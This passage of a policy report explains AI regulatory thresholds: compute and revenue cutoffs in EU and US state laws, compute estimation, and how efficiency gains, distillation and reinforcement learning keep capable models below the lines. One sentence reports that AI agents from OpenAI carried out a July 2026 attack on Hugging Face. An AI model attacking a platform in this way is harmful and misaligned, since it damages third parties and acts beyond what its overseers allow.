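# AI capability gains before regulatory thresholds apply, and what they do to threshold-based regulation

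## What is a regulatory threshold for AI, and how can developers get ahead of it?

A regulatory threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal cutoff that determines which AI models or developers are subject to certain duties. Developers above the threshold may have to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report accidents to a public authority, while those below it have fewer of these duties or none. The best-known thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations, while those in California, New York and Illinois are ten times higher, at 10^26.

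Legislators set regulatory thresholds in advance, and AI development continues in the meantime. A company can therefore end up with a very capable model that the rules do not cover yet, or at all. How easily that happens depends on what a threshold measures and when anyone can measure it.

### Why laws draw a line

AI models gain ability gradually as developers train them with more data and computation, so there is no particular size at which they become dangerous, and a model just under a threshold differs little from one just over it. A statute still has to establish whether it covers each company, preferably before the company spends money on training a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools to implement policy".

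Thresholds also keep small firms out of rules that legislators meant for large ones. The findings that open California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that legislators wanted to follow the most advanced models without burdening the smaller companies behind them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Commission uses a number to recognise a general-purpose model because such models can do too many things for anyone to list their abilities precisely, and because many small companies need a test they can easily apply to themselves.

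A threshold that is too low brings harmless models under supervision, while one that is too high misses dangerous models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds only as a first filter, to decide whose models a regulator should know about and who must investigate the risks. Closer tests would then determine which safeguards a model needs. On this view, a threshold can be useful even if it tracks danger only roughly, provided that few dangerous models fall below it.

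### Compute, capability and entity thresholds

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in response to data. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Training compute is an indirect measure of a model's abilities, linked to them only statistically. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in which models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, and Heim and Koessler note that smaller errors tend to go with greater ability.

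The main advantage of using compute as a threshold is that developers can estimate it before a model exists, because they have to reserve chips before a large training run. An outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold mostly applies to well-funded companies.

A capability threshold is a dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards if a model has it, such as expert-level help in making a biological weapon. It measures danger much more directly than a compute threshold does, but testers need a model to test, and the tests are far harder to carry out than a calculation of compute. The EU's AI Act uses a relative capability standard. It places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of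 the most advanced models. The European Commission does not read this as a fixed level, so the bar should rise as the best models improve. The Act's compute threshold serves as a proxy for this standard.

An entity threshold applies to the company instead of the model. The three American states use one in addition to their compute threshold. A developer has heavier duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. This can be checked once a year from company accounts, without examining any model. But revenue is a better measure of whether a company can afford compliance than of whether it is building something dangerous, and it can lag behind the company's technical progress. A young company with rich investors and few customers could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and have only the lighter duties until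 the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

Heim and Koessler also consider the number of a model's users, which nobody knows before release, and effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. They judge effective compute, capability tests and direct estimates of risk to be better guides to risk than training compute alone. For now, they would use none of these measures as a first filter, because none is both easy to measure and available early.

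### How to estimate training compute

For many language models the calculation fits on one line:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The European Commission accepts the formula as an approximation for some large "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token.

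Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the European threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one. The developer would have to notify the European Commission but would have no obligations under SB 53 for this model. A model with the same number of parameters would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the Californian threshold of 10^26 operations.

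A developer can also calculate the same total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieved in practice. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its peak speed. Training the example model would take about 190,000 of these chips running for a week at that speed, or twice as many at 50 per cent utilisation.

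Under the European Commission's guidelines, an estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent, in the provider's best judgement. For the example model, that leaves a range of roughly 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, and the legal result is the same at both ends. Near a threshold, an error of that size can change the result. A provider that estimates 0.9 × 10^25 in good faith may find during training that it will use 1.1 × 10^25, so the Commission expects providers to keep tracking the total and to notify it if the total is going to cross the threshold.

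Each law defines which computation counts toward the total. All three states count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which refine a trained model with further examples or rewards. The EU counts these too, plus the computation a provider uses to generate private synthetic training data, including data it discards. It excludes safety testing and failed experiments. In distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, it also excludes the compute used to train the larger "parent" model.

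Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in the main training run towards a threshold, because in 2024 fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. If both figures are right, a model can become much more capable without moving noticeably closer to the threshold, even if fine-tuning compute is counted.

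### The lines in four laws

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to notify the US government of any work on models above it, describe how they protected those models from theft, and share the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its threshold is still the reference point for most state bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

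California enacted its frontier AI law in September 2025, and New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Illinois became the third state to adopt the same core template when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws define a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

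| Law | Compute line | Main duties of every developer above the line | Added duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | No revenue line |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report on release; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use |
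| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report on release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | As in California; also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of supervision |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report on release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; protect whistleblowers | As in California; also undergo a yearly independent audit |

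The state laws require little of developers below the revenue line. Their transparency reports under SB 53, for example, cover matters such as a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large developers must describe how they look for catastrophic risk, which the statutes define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Illinois's audit requirement goes furthest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that it is the first in the United States.

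New York's RAISE Act originally used a compute-based definition of a large developer. The March 2026 amendment replaced it with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

The European threshold differs from the American ones in legal effect as well as in level. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the rule, a model above 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The provider can try to show that its model lacks them, though its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. In California the threshold is part of the legal definition, so officials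 cannot extend the law to a smaller model that worries them. An early version of SB 53 would have had the attorney general propose a remedy to the legislature in such cases, but CSIS reports that legislators dropped the provision.

According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above the 10^26 FLOP threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between that and the lower threshold of 10^25. These are outside estimates and can miss models whose developers disclose little. A legal analysis on Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

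### Three senses of "before"

A developer can be "before" a threshold in size, in time, or in the life of a particular model.

A model falls below a size threshold when its training compute is too low, whatever the model can do. The 400-billion-parameter model above falls below California's. New York's legislators first tried to address this problem by including a second definition of a frontier model, for models made by distillation, in the original bill published by the New York State Senate. The final text doesn't include this definition. CSIS suggests that legislators realised other techniques could also produce small, powerful models.

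Developers can get ahead of a threshold by releasing a model before the rules take effect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, a model that reached the European market in July 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, while an identical model released in September 2025 was subject to the duties immediately.

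The remaining sense concerns the event that triggers a duty, which may not have happened even when the model is large enough and the law is in force. Suppose a Californian company finishes training a model in January, lets its own engineers use it until June, and then sells access to the public. Its transparency report is due in June, because SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The original bill for the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counted a developer's own use as deployment, with exceptions for purposes such as training and testing, but the amended act uses California's wording.

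Some duties apply before release. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough compute, and a large developer has to report on the risks of internal use. On paper, the European Commission goes further. It expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate crosses the threshold, and it treats the model as regulated from the start of that run.

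A company can combine these positions. It might use a model internally until shortly before a law takes effect, then release it so that it counts as an existing product, and meanwhile distil a successor that stays permanently below the threshold.

### Deliberate avoidance and ordinary progress

Some developers may deliberately stay outside a rule by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, bringing a release forward by a month, or keeping a model in-house to put off a report. Others will stay outside it without considering the law. Computation is expensive, so engineers look for ways to use less of it, and a team that halves the computation in a training run also halves the amount counted toward the threshold. All four laws use quantities and events to define who is covered, so motive makes no difference. However, a provider that crosses the European threshold and fails to notify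 the Commission is breaking the law and may be fined.

The distinction between circumventing a threshold and ordinary technical progress still matters for judging the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are fairly hard to circumvent, because a developer that cuts its training compute will generally get a less capable, and so less risky, model. They treat gains in algorithmic efficiency separately, as gradual technical progress rather than circumvention. But their argument about circumvention holds only while the training method stays the same. Once a better method achieves the same capability with less compute, a developer can stay under the threshold without giving up that capability. Ordinary progress is therefore the harder problem, even when no developer is trying to avoid the threshold.

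The two problems also call for different remedies. A regulator can counter avoidance by tightening the rules for counting compute. The European Commission, for example, requires a provider that merges several models into one to add up the compute behind all of them, so splitting a training run into parts brings no advantage. Such rules do not help against technical progress, because the compute is counted correctly but the threshold is out of date. *Recital 111* of the AI Act calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that should change with improvements in algorithms and hardware. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

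## How much capability can be reached below a training-compute threshold?

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, a model trained with so little compute is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

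Models trained below a compute threshold are becoming more capable, partly because training methods improve each year and produce more capability from the same amount of computation. Developers also add capability through methods whose computation counts only partly or not at all toward the legal thresholds, such as training a model on a larger model's outputs or giving a finished model more time to work on a problem.

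### How fast the required compute falls

The first of these processes can be put into a formula. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then t years after a chosen reference year

effective compute = C × g^t

where C is training compute in FLOP. With g = 3, a training run of 10^26 FLOP carried out two years after the reference year is worth 9 × 10^26 FLOP with the older methods. A compute threshold limits only C, so a developer that stays just below it can still train a better model every year.

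To find out how soon a particular capability becomes cheap enough to fall below a line, one holds effective compute constant and solves for the time. The training compute that the capability requires falls by a factor of F in

t = log F / log g

years. Going from the American threshold to the European one is a tenfold fall, so F is 10. The last column of the table below uses fourteen months, roughly the time between California's enactment of SB 53 and McCandlish's disclosure.

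| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Required compute halves every | Time for a 10^26 capability to need only 10^25 | Compute it needs after fourteen months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 16 | 3 months | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| 60 | 2 months | 7 months | 8.4 × 10^23 |

The 10^26 figure dates from October 2023. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a capability that required 10^26 FLOP with that month's methods would require about a thirtieth as much by December 2026, which is also well below the European threshold.

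The four rates come from three studies. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, compared how well the models predicted text in standard collections, and fitted a scaling law in which efficiency could improve from year to year. The compute needed for a given quality of prediction halved about every eight months, which makes g about 3. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or a g between 1.8 and 5.3. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites a similar range of roughly 2 to 6 from earlier work.

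In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated g at about 6. It placed the results of many benchmarks on a single capability scale and compared each model's position with its estimated training compute.

The two highest rates come from Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of a general capability index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines gave a g of about 16, and an average weighted by his own judgement gave about 60. He warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes.

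Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, the main training run on large amounts of text, so they miss the gains from reinforcement learning and other later stages, which the other two studies include. Scher also follows only the most efficient model at each capability level, while Ho and colleagues fit a trend through models of varying efficiency. Scher's method counts anything that helps a later model as algorithmic progress, including training on questions like those in the index or on a stronger model's outputs.

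The latecomer's rate is arguably the right one for a compute threshold, because a developer below the threshold is free to use all of these shortcuts. But a small model that matches a large one's benchmark scores may still be worse at long or unfamiliar tasks. Rates of 16 and 60 could therefore overstate how quickly the training compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, even if they are correct for the index.

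A constant g is also an assumption, and evidence from 2026 suggests that progress has sped up. The research organisation METR investigated how much Anthropic's AI systems were accelerating the company's work. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR judged that AI systems doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. Larger training runs also contribute to capability, so this estimate does not isolate efficiency gains. If efficiency gains alone came twice as fast, g would be squared. A g of 3 would become 9, and the tenfold fall would take a little over one year instead of two.

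OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training, also began to fall faster. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models in November 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, put the fall at about 0.022 per year until early 2026 and about 0.156 per year after that, seven times as fast. A common formula for the loss L, which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also use, shows why this is hard to interpret:

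L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

Here P and D again stand for parameters and training tokens, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and researchers fit the other constants to data. A developer can lower the loss by increasing P and D, which takes more compute, or by finding better methods or data, which in effect changes the constants and may not take more compute. The published losses do not show how much each approach contributed. OpenAI also measured these losses on a small set of its own code, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

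### The most capable models and the 10^26 line

McCandlish's disclosure, posted on X on 4 December 2026, is more direct evidence because it concerns actual models and an actual legal threshold. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, that he wrote that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses to train Claude. He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up further as AI took over more of the research on them, even without much larger training runs. He still called compute an important foundation of AI development. Another Chinese outlet, 机器之心, adds in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that many of the models were trained with far less than 10^26 FLOPs.

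McCandlish gave no total for any single model and did not say how Anthropic counts compute. 机器之心 describes his figure as the compute for a single training run, while California's total also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations in its main run and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would be below 10^26 by the narrower count and above it by California's. He may well have used the legal definition, since he was writing about regulation, but nobody outside the company can check.

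There is also little independent confirmation of the claim. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* attributes it to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, but he and McCandlish work for the same company. Epoch's outside estimates are at least consistent with the claim, since none of the three models that Epoch had placed above 10^26 by May 2026 was a Claude model.

Anthropic had reasons both to make this statement and to withhold it. The statement reflects well on the company, which believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. But laboratories usually keep such figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. The figures also support a stricter rule, a 10^25 threshold that Anthropic had proposed in June and that he thought might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company trying to avoid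 regulation would have had little reason to publish them.

According to IT之家, McCandlish also argued that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. This claim is weaker because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and McCandlish himself said that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures.

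OpenAI's GPT-5 is an earlier example of capability rising while training compute fell. OpenAI released its predecessor, GPT-4.5, one of the three models on Epoch's list, in February 2025. Each major GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that trend. But Epoch concluded that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and probably less training compute in total. This too is an outside estimate. If it is right, GPT-5 was further from the regulatory threshold than GPT-4.5, despite being more capable.

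Transformer gives two reasons, neither related to regulation. The first is a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve users and run experiments. The second is that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, mainly by training models to reason. Epoch's researchers regarded the chip shortage as temporary and expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

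Forecasts of how many models would exceed the threshold may have been too high for the same reasons. When SB 53 was new, the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) cited an Epoch projection of about ten models at or above 10^26 by 2026. In May 2026, Epoch's list had three. The year was not over, and the list may be incomplete, but the shortfall fits McCandlish's remark that outsiders overestimate training compute.

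Developers therefore have a financial reason to save training compute even where no threshold applies. But commercial pressure can also increase training compute. A model with fewer parameters is cheaper to run, so a developer that expects many users may train a small model on far more data, even though a larger model could reach the same quality with less training compute. The developer can then end up closer to a threshold than its model's capability would suggest.

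### What adds capability, and what counts toward the total

Efficiency gains reduce the training compute a developer needs, however it is counted. Whether other techniques keep a model below a threshold depends on how the law counts compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises an analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using unusually large amounts of compute at inference. Distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning raise the same problem.

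| Technique | How it adds capability | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on selected examples | Counts | Counts |
| Reuse of components | Starts from parts that someone has already trained | Compute behind merged models adds up | No specific rule |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training | Counts, together with the earlier training | Appears to count as a modification |
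| Distillation | Transfers abilities from a larger model through its outputs | Larger model's training does not count | No specific rule |
| Synthetic data | Supplies examples that a model has written | Counts if the data are private | No specific rule |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards successful attempts at a task | Counts | Counts |
| Inference compute | Gives a trained model more work to do per answer | Does not count | Does not count |

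Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while adding relatively little to its total training compute, so large gains are possible below a threshold even when the threshold counts this compute. The developer gives the model tasks with checkable answers, lets it make many attempts, and adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, so one can look for models with the same loss but different capabilities. IT之家 reports his comparison, which uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 142.5. The later o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6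 and 3.7 Sonnet rose from 130 to 133 to 140 with almost no change in loss.

GPT-4.5 had clearly the best loss of these OpenAI models, at 0.876, but scored only 137. It is also the only one that Epoch places above 10^26. On Epoch's estimates, the California threshold would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the more capable o3. These figures do not show how much compute the later stages used, so they cannot establish how much the improvement required. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, their training totals will rise, and this mismatch may shrink.

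Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a similar pattern across the industry, with faster progress on three of four measures from about the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and models that write out their reasoning. These changes came within a few months of one another, so Epoch cannot say how much each contributed. The fourth measure, based on a programming benchmark that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

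Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out that figure, it uses one-third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

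Training the 400-billion-parameter model from the previous section took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A second company could use up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider, although that is more than the European threshold for an entire model. The one-third rule keeps the thousands of businesses that make small adjustments to open models from being treated as providers. But it is a poor measure of added danger if improvements after the main training run can add as much capability as Heim and Koessler's figures suggest.

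SB 53 has no such fraction. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a model's total includes the original run and any "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. Suppose one company trains and publishes a model using 7 × 10^25 operations, and another company adds 4 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, yet on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer, because neither has used more than 10^26 operations itself.

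Reusing components or expanding a trained model lets a developer avoid repeating work. An expanded model keeps most of what it has learned, so the developer needs compute only for the additional training. The European rules remove the legal advantage by counting the earlier compute, provided that the developer knows how much was used. A developer building on an open model from a company that never published its training compute would have to estimate it.

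In distillation, the largest part of the work can disappear from the count. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has it write 5 trillion tokens of text and trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. At about two operations per parameter for each token, writing the text takes

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

and training the smaller model takes

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

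The European total is 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the threshold. It includes the compute used to generate the private training text but leaves out the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model. Adding that would bring the total to about 4 × 10^25, four times the threshold. The exclusion is reasonable because the small model is unlikely to have all of the large one's abilities, and counting the large model's compute again for every small descendant would bring many harmless products under supervision. But it also means that the total gives almost no information about how capable a distilled model is.

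None of these totals includes inference compute spent on users' questions. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish two ways of using it. A model can work sequentially, by writing a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or in parallel, by producing many separate answers from which a person or program selects one. If each attempt at a problem has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is

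1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 per cent.

Fifty attempts of 10,000 tokens each with the 400-billion-parameter model take 4 × 10^17 FLOP in total, which is negligible compared with the training run. The method works only if someone can recognise the right answer, for example by running tests on a computer program.

Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples repeatedly. But in the results that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues set out to explain, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, so each equal gain requires several times as much compute as the one before. Cutting training compute this much could therefore make every answer very expensive. That would rule out most ordinary uses, but it might not deter someone who needs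 a single dangerous answer.

Legislators could not easily count inference compute toward the threshold, because it is used after training, depends on what users ask, and grows for as long as the model is in service. By the formulas above, the 400-billion-parameter model would have used as much compute on answers as on training once it had processed 45 trillion tokens, three times the length of its training data. With enough traffic, even a harmless model would pass any combined threshold. Compute per answer is more closely related to capability, but a developer does not know before training how much of it customers will choose to pay for.

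### Whether the largest runs stay ahead

Defenders of compute thresholds have a substantial reply, set out most fully in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The paper distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model with a given capability. The performance effect is that each developer can train a more capable model with the compute it already has.

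Suppose a leading company can afford a training run of 10^27 FLOP and a small company can afford one of 10^25, and that training methods become three times as efficient over a year. The small company can now match what took 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier. The leading company can reach a level of capability that would have taken 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which nobody had reached before. The leader still has a hundred times as much effective compute. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the developers with the most compute will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that these will spread to others later.

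If so, a threshold can work even though older capabilities keep falling below it. The first model with a dangerous ability will probably be very large and therefore regulated. Its developer has to look for the danger and report it, and society has some time to prepare before smaller developers catch up. The largest runs have also been growing: Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for frontier models increases by a factor of four to five each year, or tenfold in about a year and a half.

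The formula for required compute also gives the length of this warning. If an ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it becomes reachable below 10^26 FLOP after log 5 / log g years. That is about a year and a half at g = 3, seven months at g = 16, and less than five months at g = 60. As a rough comparison, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers, who are short of chips, about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Following includes distillation, adopting methods that American laboratories have already proven, and theft. These figures describe general capability, not thresholds, but they suggest that a warning period would be closer to months than to years.

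McCandlish's statement is a serious problem for the reply as applied to 10^26. Some models that advanced the frontier were below the threshold when they came out, so there was no warning period for any new ability that appeared in them. Pilz and colleagues' argument allows for this, because they compare developers with access to similar methods, whereas laboratories keep their best methods secret. A company whose methods are ten times as efficient as a competitor's can match a run of 5 × 10^26 with one of 5 × 10^25.

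The performance effect also depends on a developer's whole supply of compute, whereas a threshold counts only the compute used to train one model. Anthropic and OpenAI have far more chips than a small company, and they use many of them to run experiments, find better training methods and serve customers. This larger supply may therefore still explain why they lead, even when the training compute of any one model doesn't reflect it. The performance effect can support a claim about which companies will be first, but not one about the size of their models.

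McCandlish was writing about released models, but 机器之心 reports that Anthropic also had three unreleased ones, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the most capable model Anthropic had released. Anthropic has not published how much compute it used to train the November model, but if it used more than 10^26 operations, the frontier inside the company was above the threshold.

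The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP performs better on this test. McCandlish expected a threshold at that level to bring more Claude models under regulation, which implies that some of them fall between 10^25 and the higher threshold of 10^26. By the estimates in the table, a threshold ten times lower delays the same problem by seven months to two years.

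## What happens between a law's adoption and the date it binds?

A model above a compute threshold can still fall outside the rules for a time if its developer releases it before they take effect. Legislators almost always leave a gap, known as lead time, between adopting a law and applying it so that companies can prepare and regulators can hire staff and write guidance. Legislators must also decide how to treat legacy models, those released before the rules take effect.

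### The dates in four laws

| Law | Adopted | Duties begin | Penalties possible from | Models released earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | No transparency report unless substantially modified |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | As in California |
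| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As each duty begins | As in California |

The European duties became legally binding in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that, during the first year, the EU's AI Office would treat companies that had signed its voluntary code of practice as acting in good faith, even if they had not yet carried out all their commitments.

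The official guidance on these duties came late. The code of practice came out on 10 July 2025, and the Commission published its guidelines eight days later (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). Companies therefore had about two weeks with both documents before the duties began, although the law was more than a year old.

The 2027 date comes from Article 111(3) of the AI Act. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted in 2026, amended the Act and postponed several other parts of it, but the current text keeps this date for older general-purpose models (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *Article 111*). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that the amendments also left the duties for models with systemic risk unchanged.

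Some of the leniency towards legacy models will outlast the 2027 deadline. The European Commission does not require providers to retrain these models, or make them unlearn data, where this is impossible for actions already taken or would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify these cases in their copyright policy and public summary of the training data.

In Illinois, different duties begin a year apart. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to file a disclosure statement about their ownership and offices from 1 January 2027. They do not need a safety framework or an independent audit until 1 January 2028. The Act sets no separate start date for transparency reports, so they appear to be due as soon as it takes effect in 2027. But McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law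 firm's summary written before the governor signed the bill, gives 2028 as the start of transparency reporting.

For large developers, this difference may matter less than it seems. Their transparency reports must summarise risk assessments made under the safety framework, but no Illinois rule requires them to have a framework in 2027. A company could comply that year with a report that contains little about catastrophic risk. However, California and New York will already require most of the same companies to have a framework.

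Lead time also lets legislators change a rule before anyone has to follow it. New York amended the RAISE Act three months after enacting it. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, appeared in the Official Journal nine days before that date and moved it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The recitals cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

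### How far AI advances during the lead time

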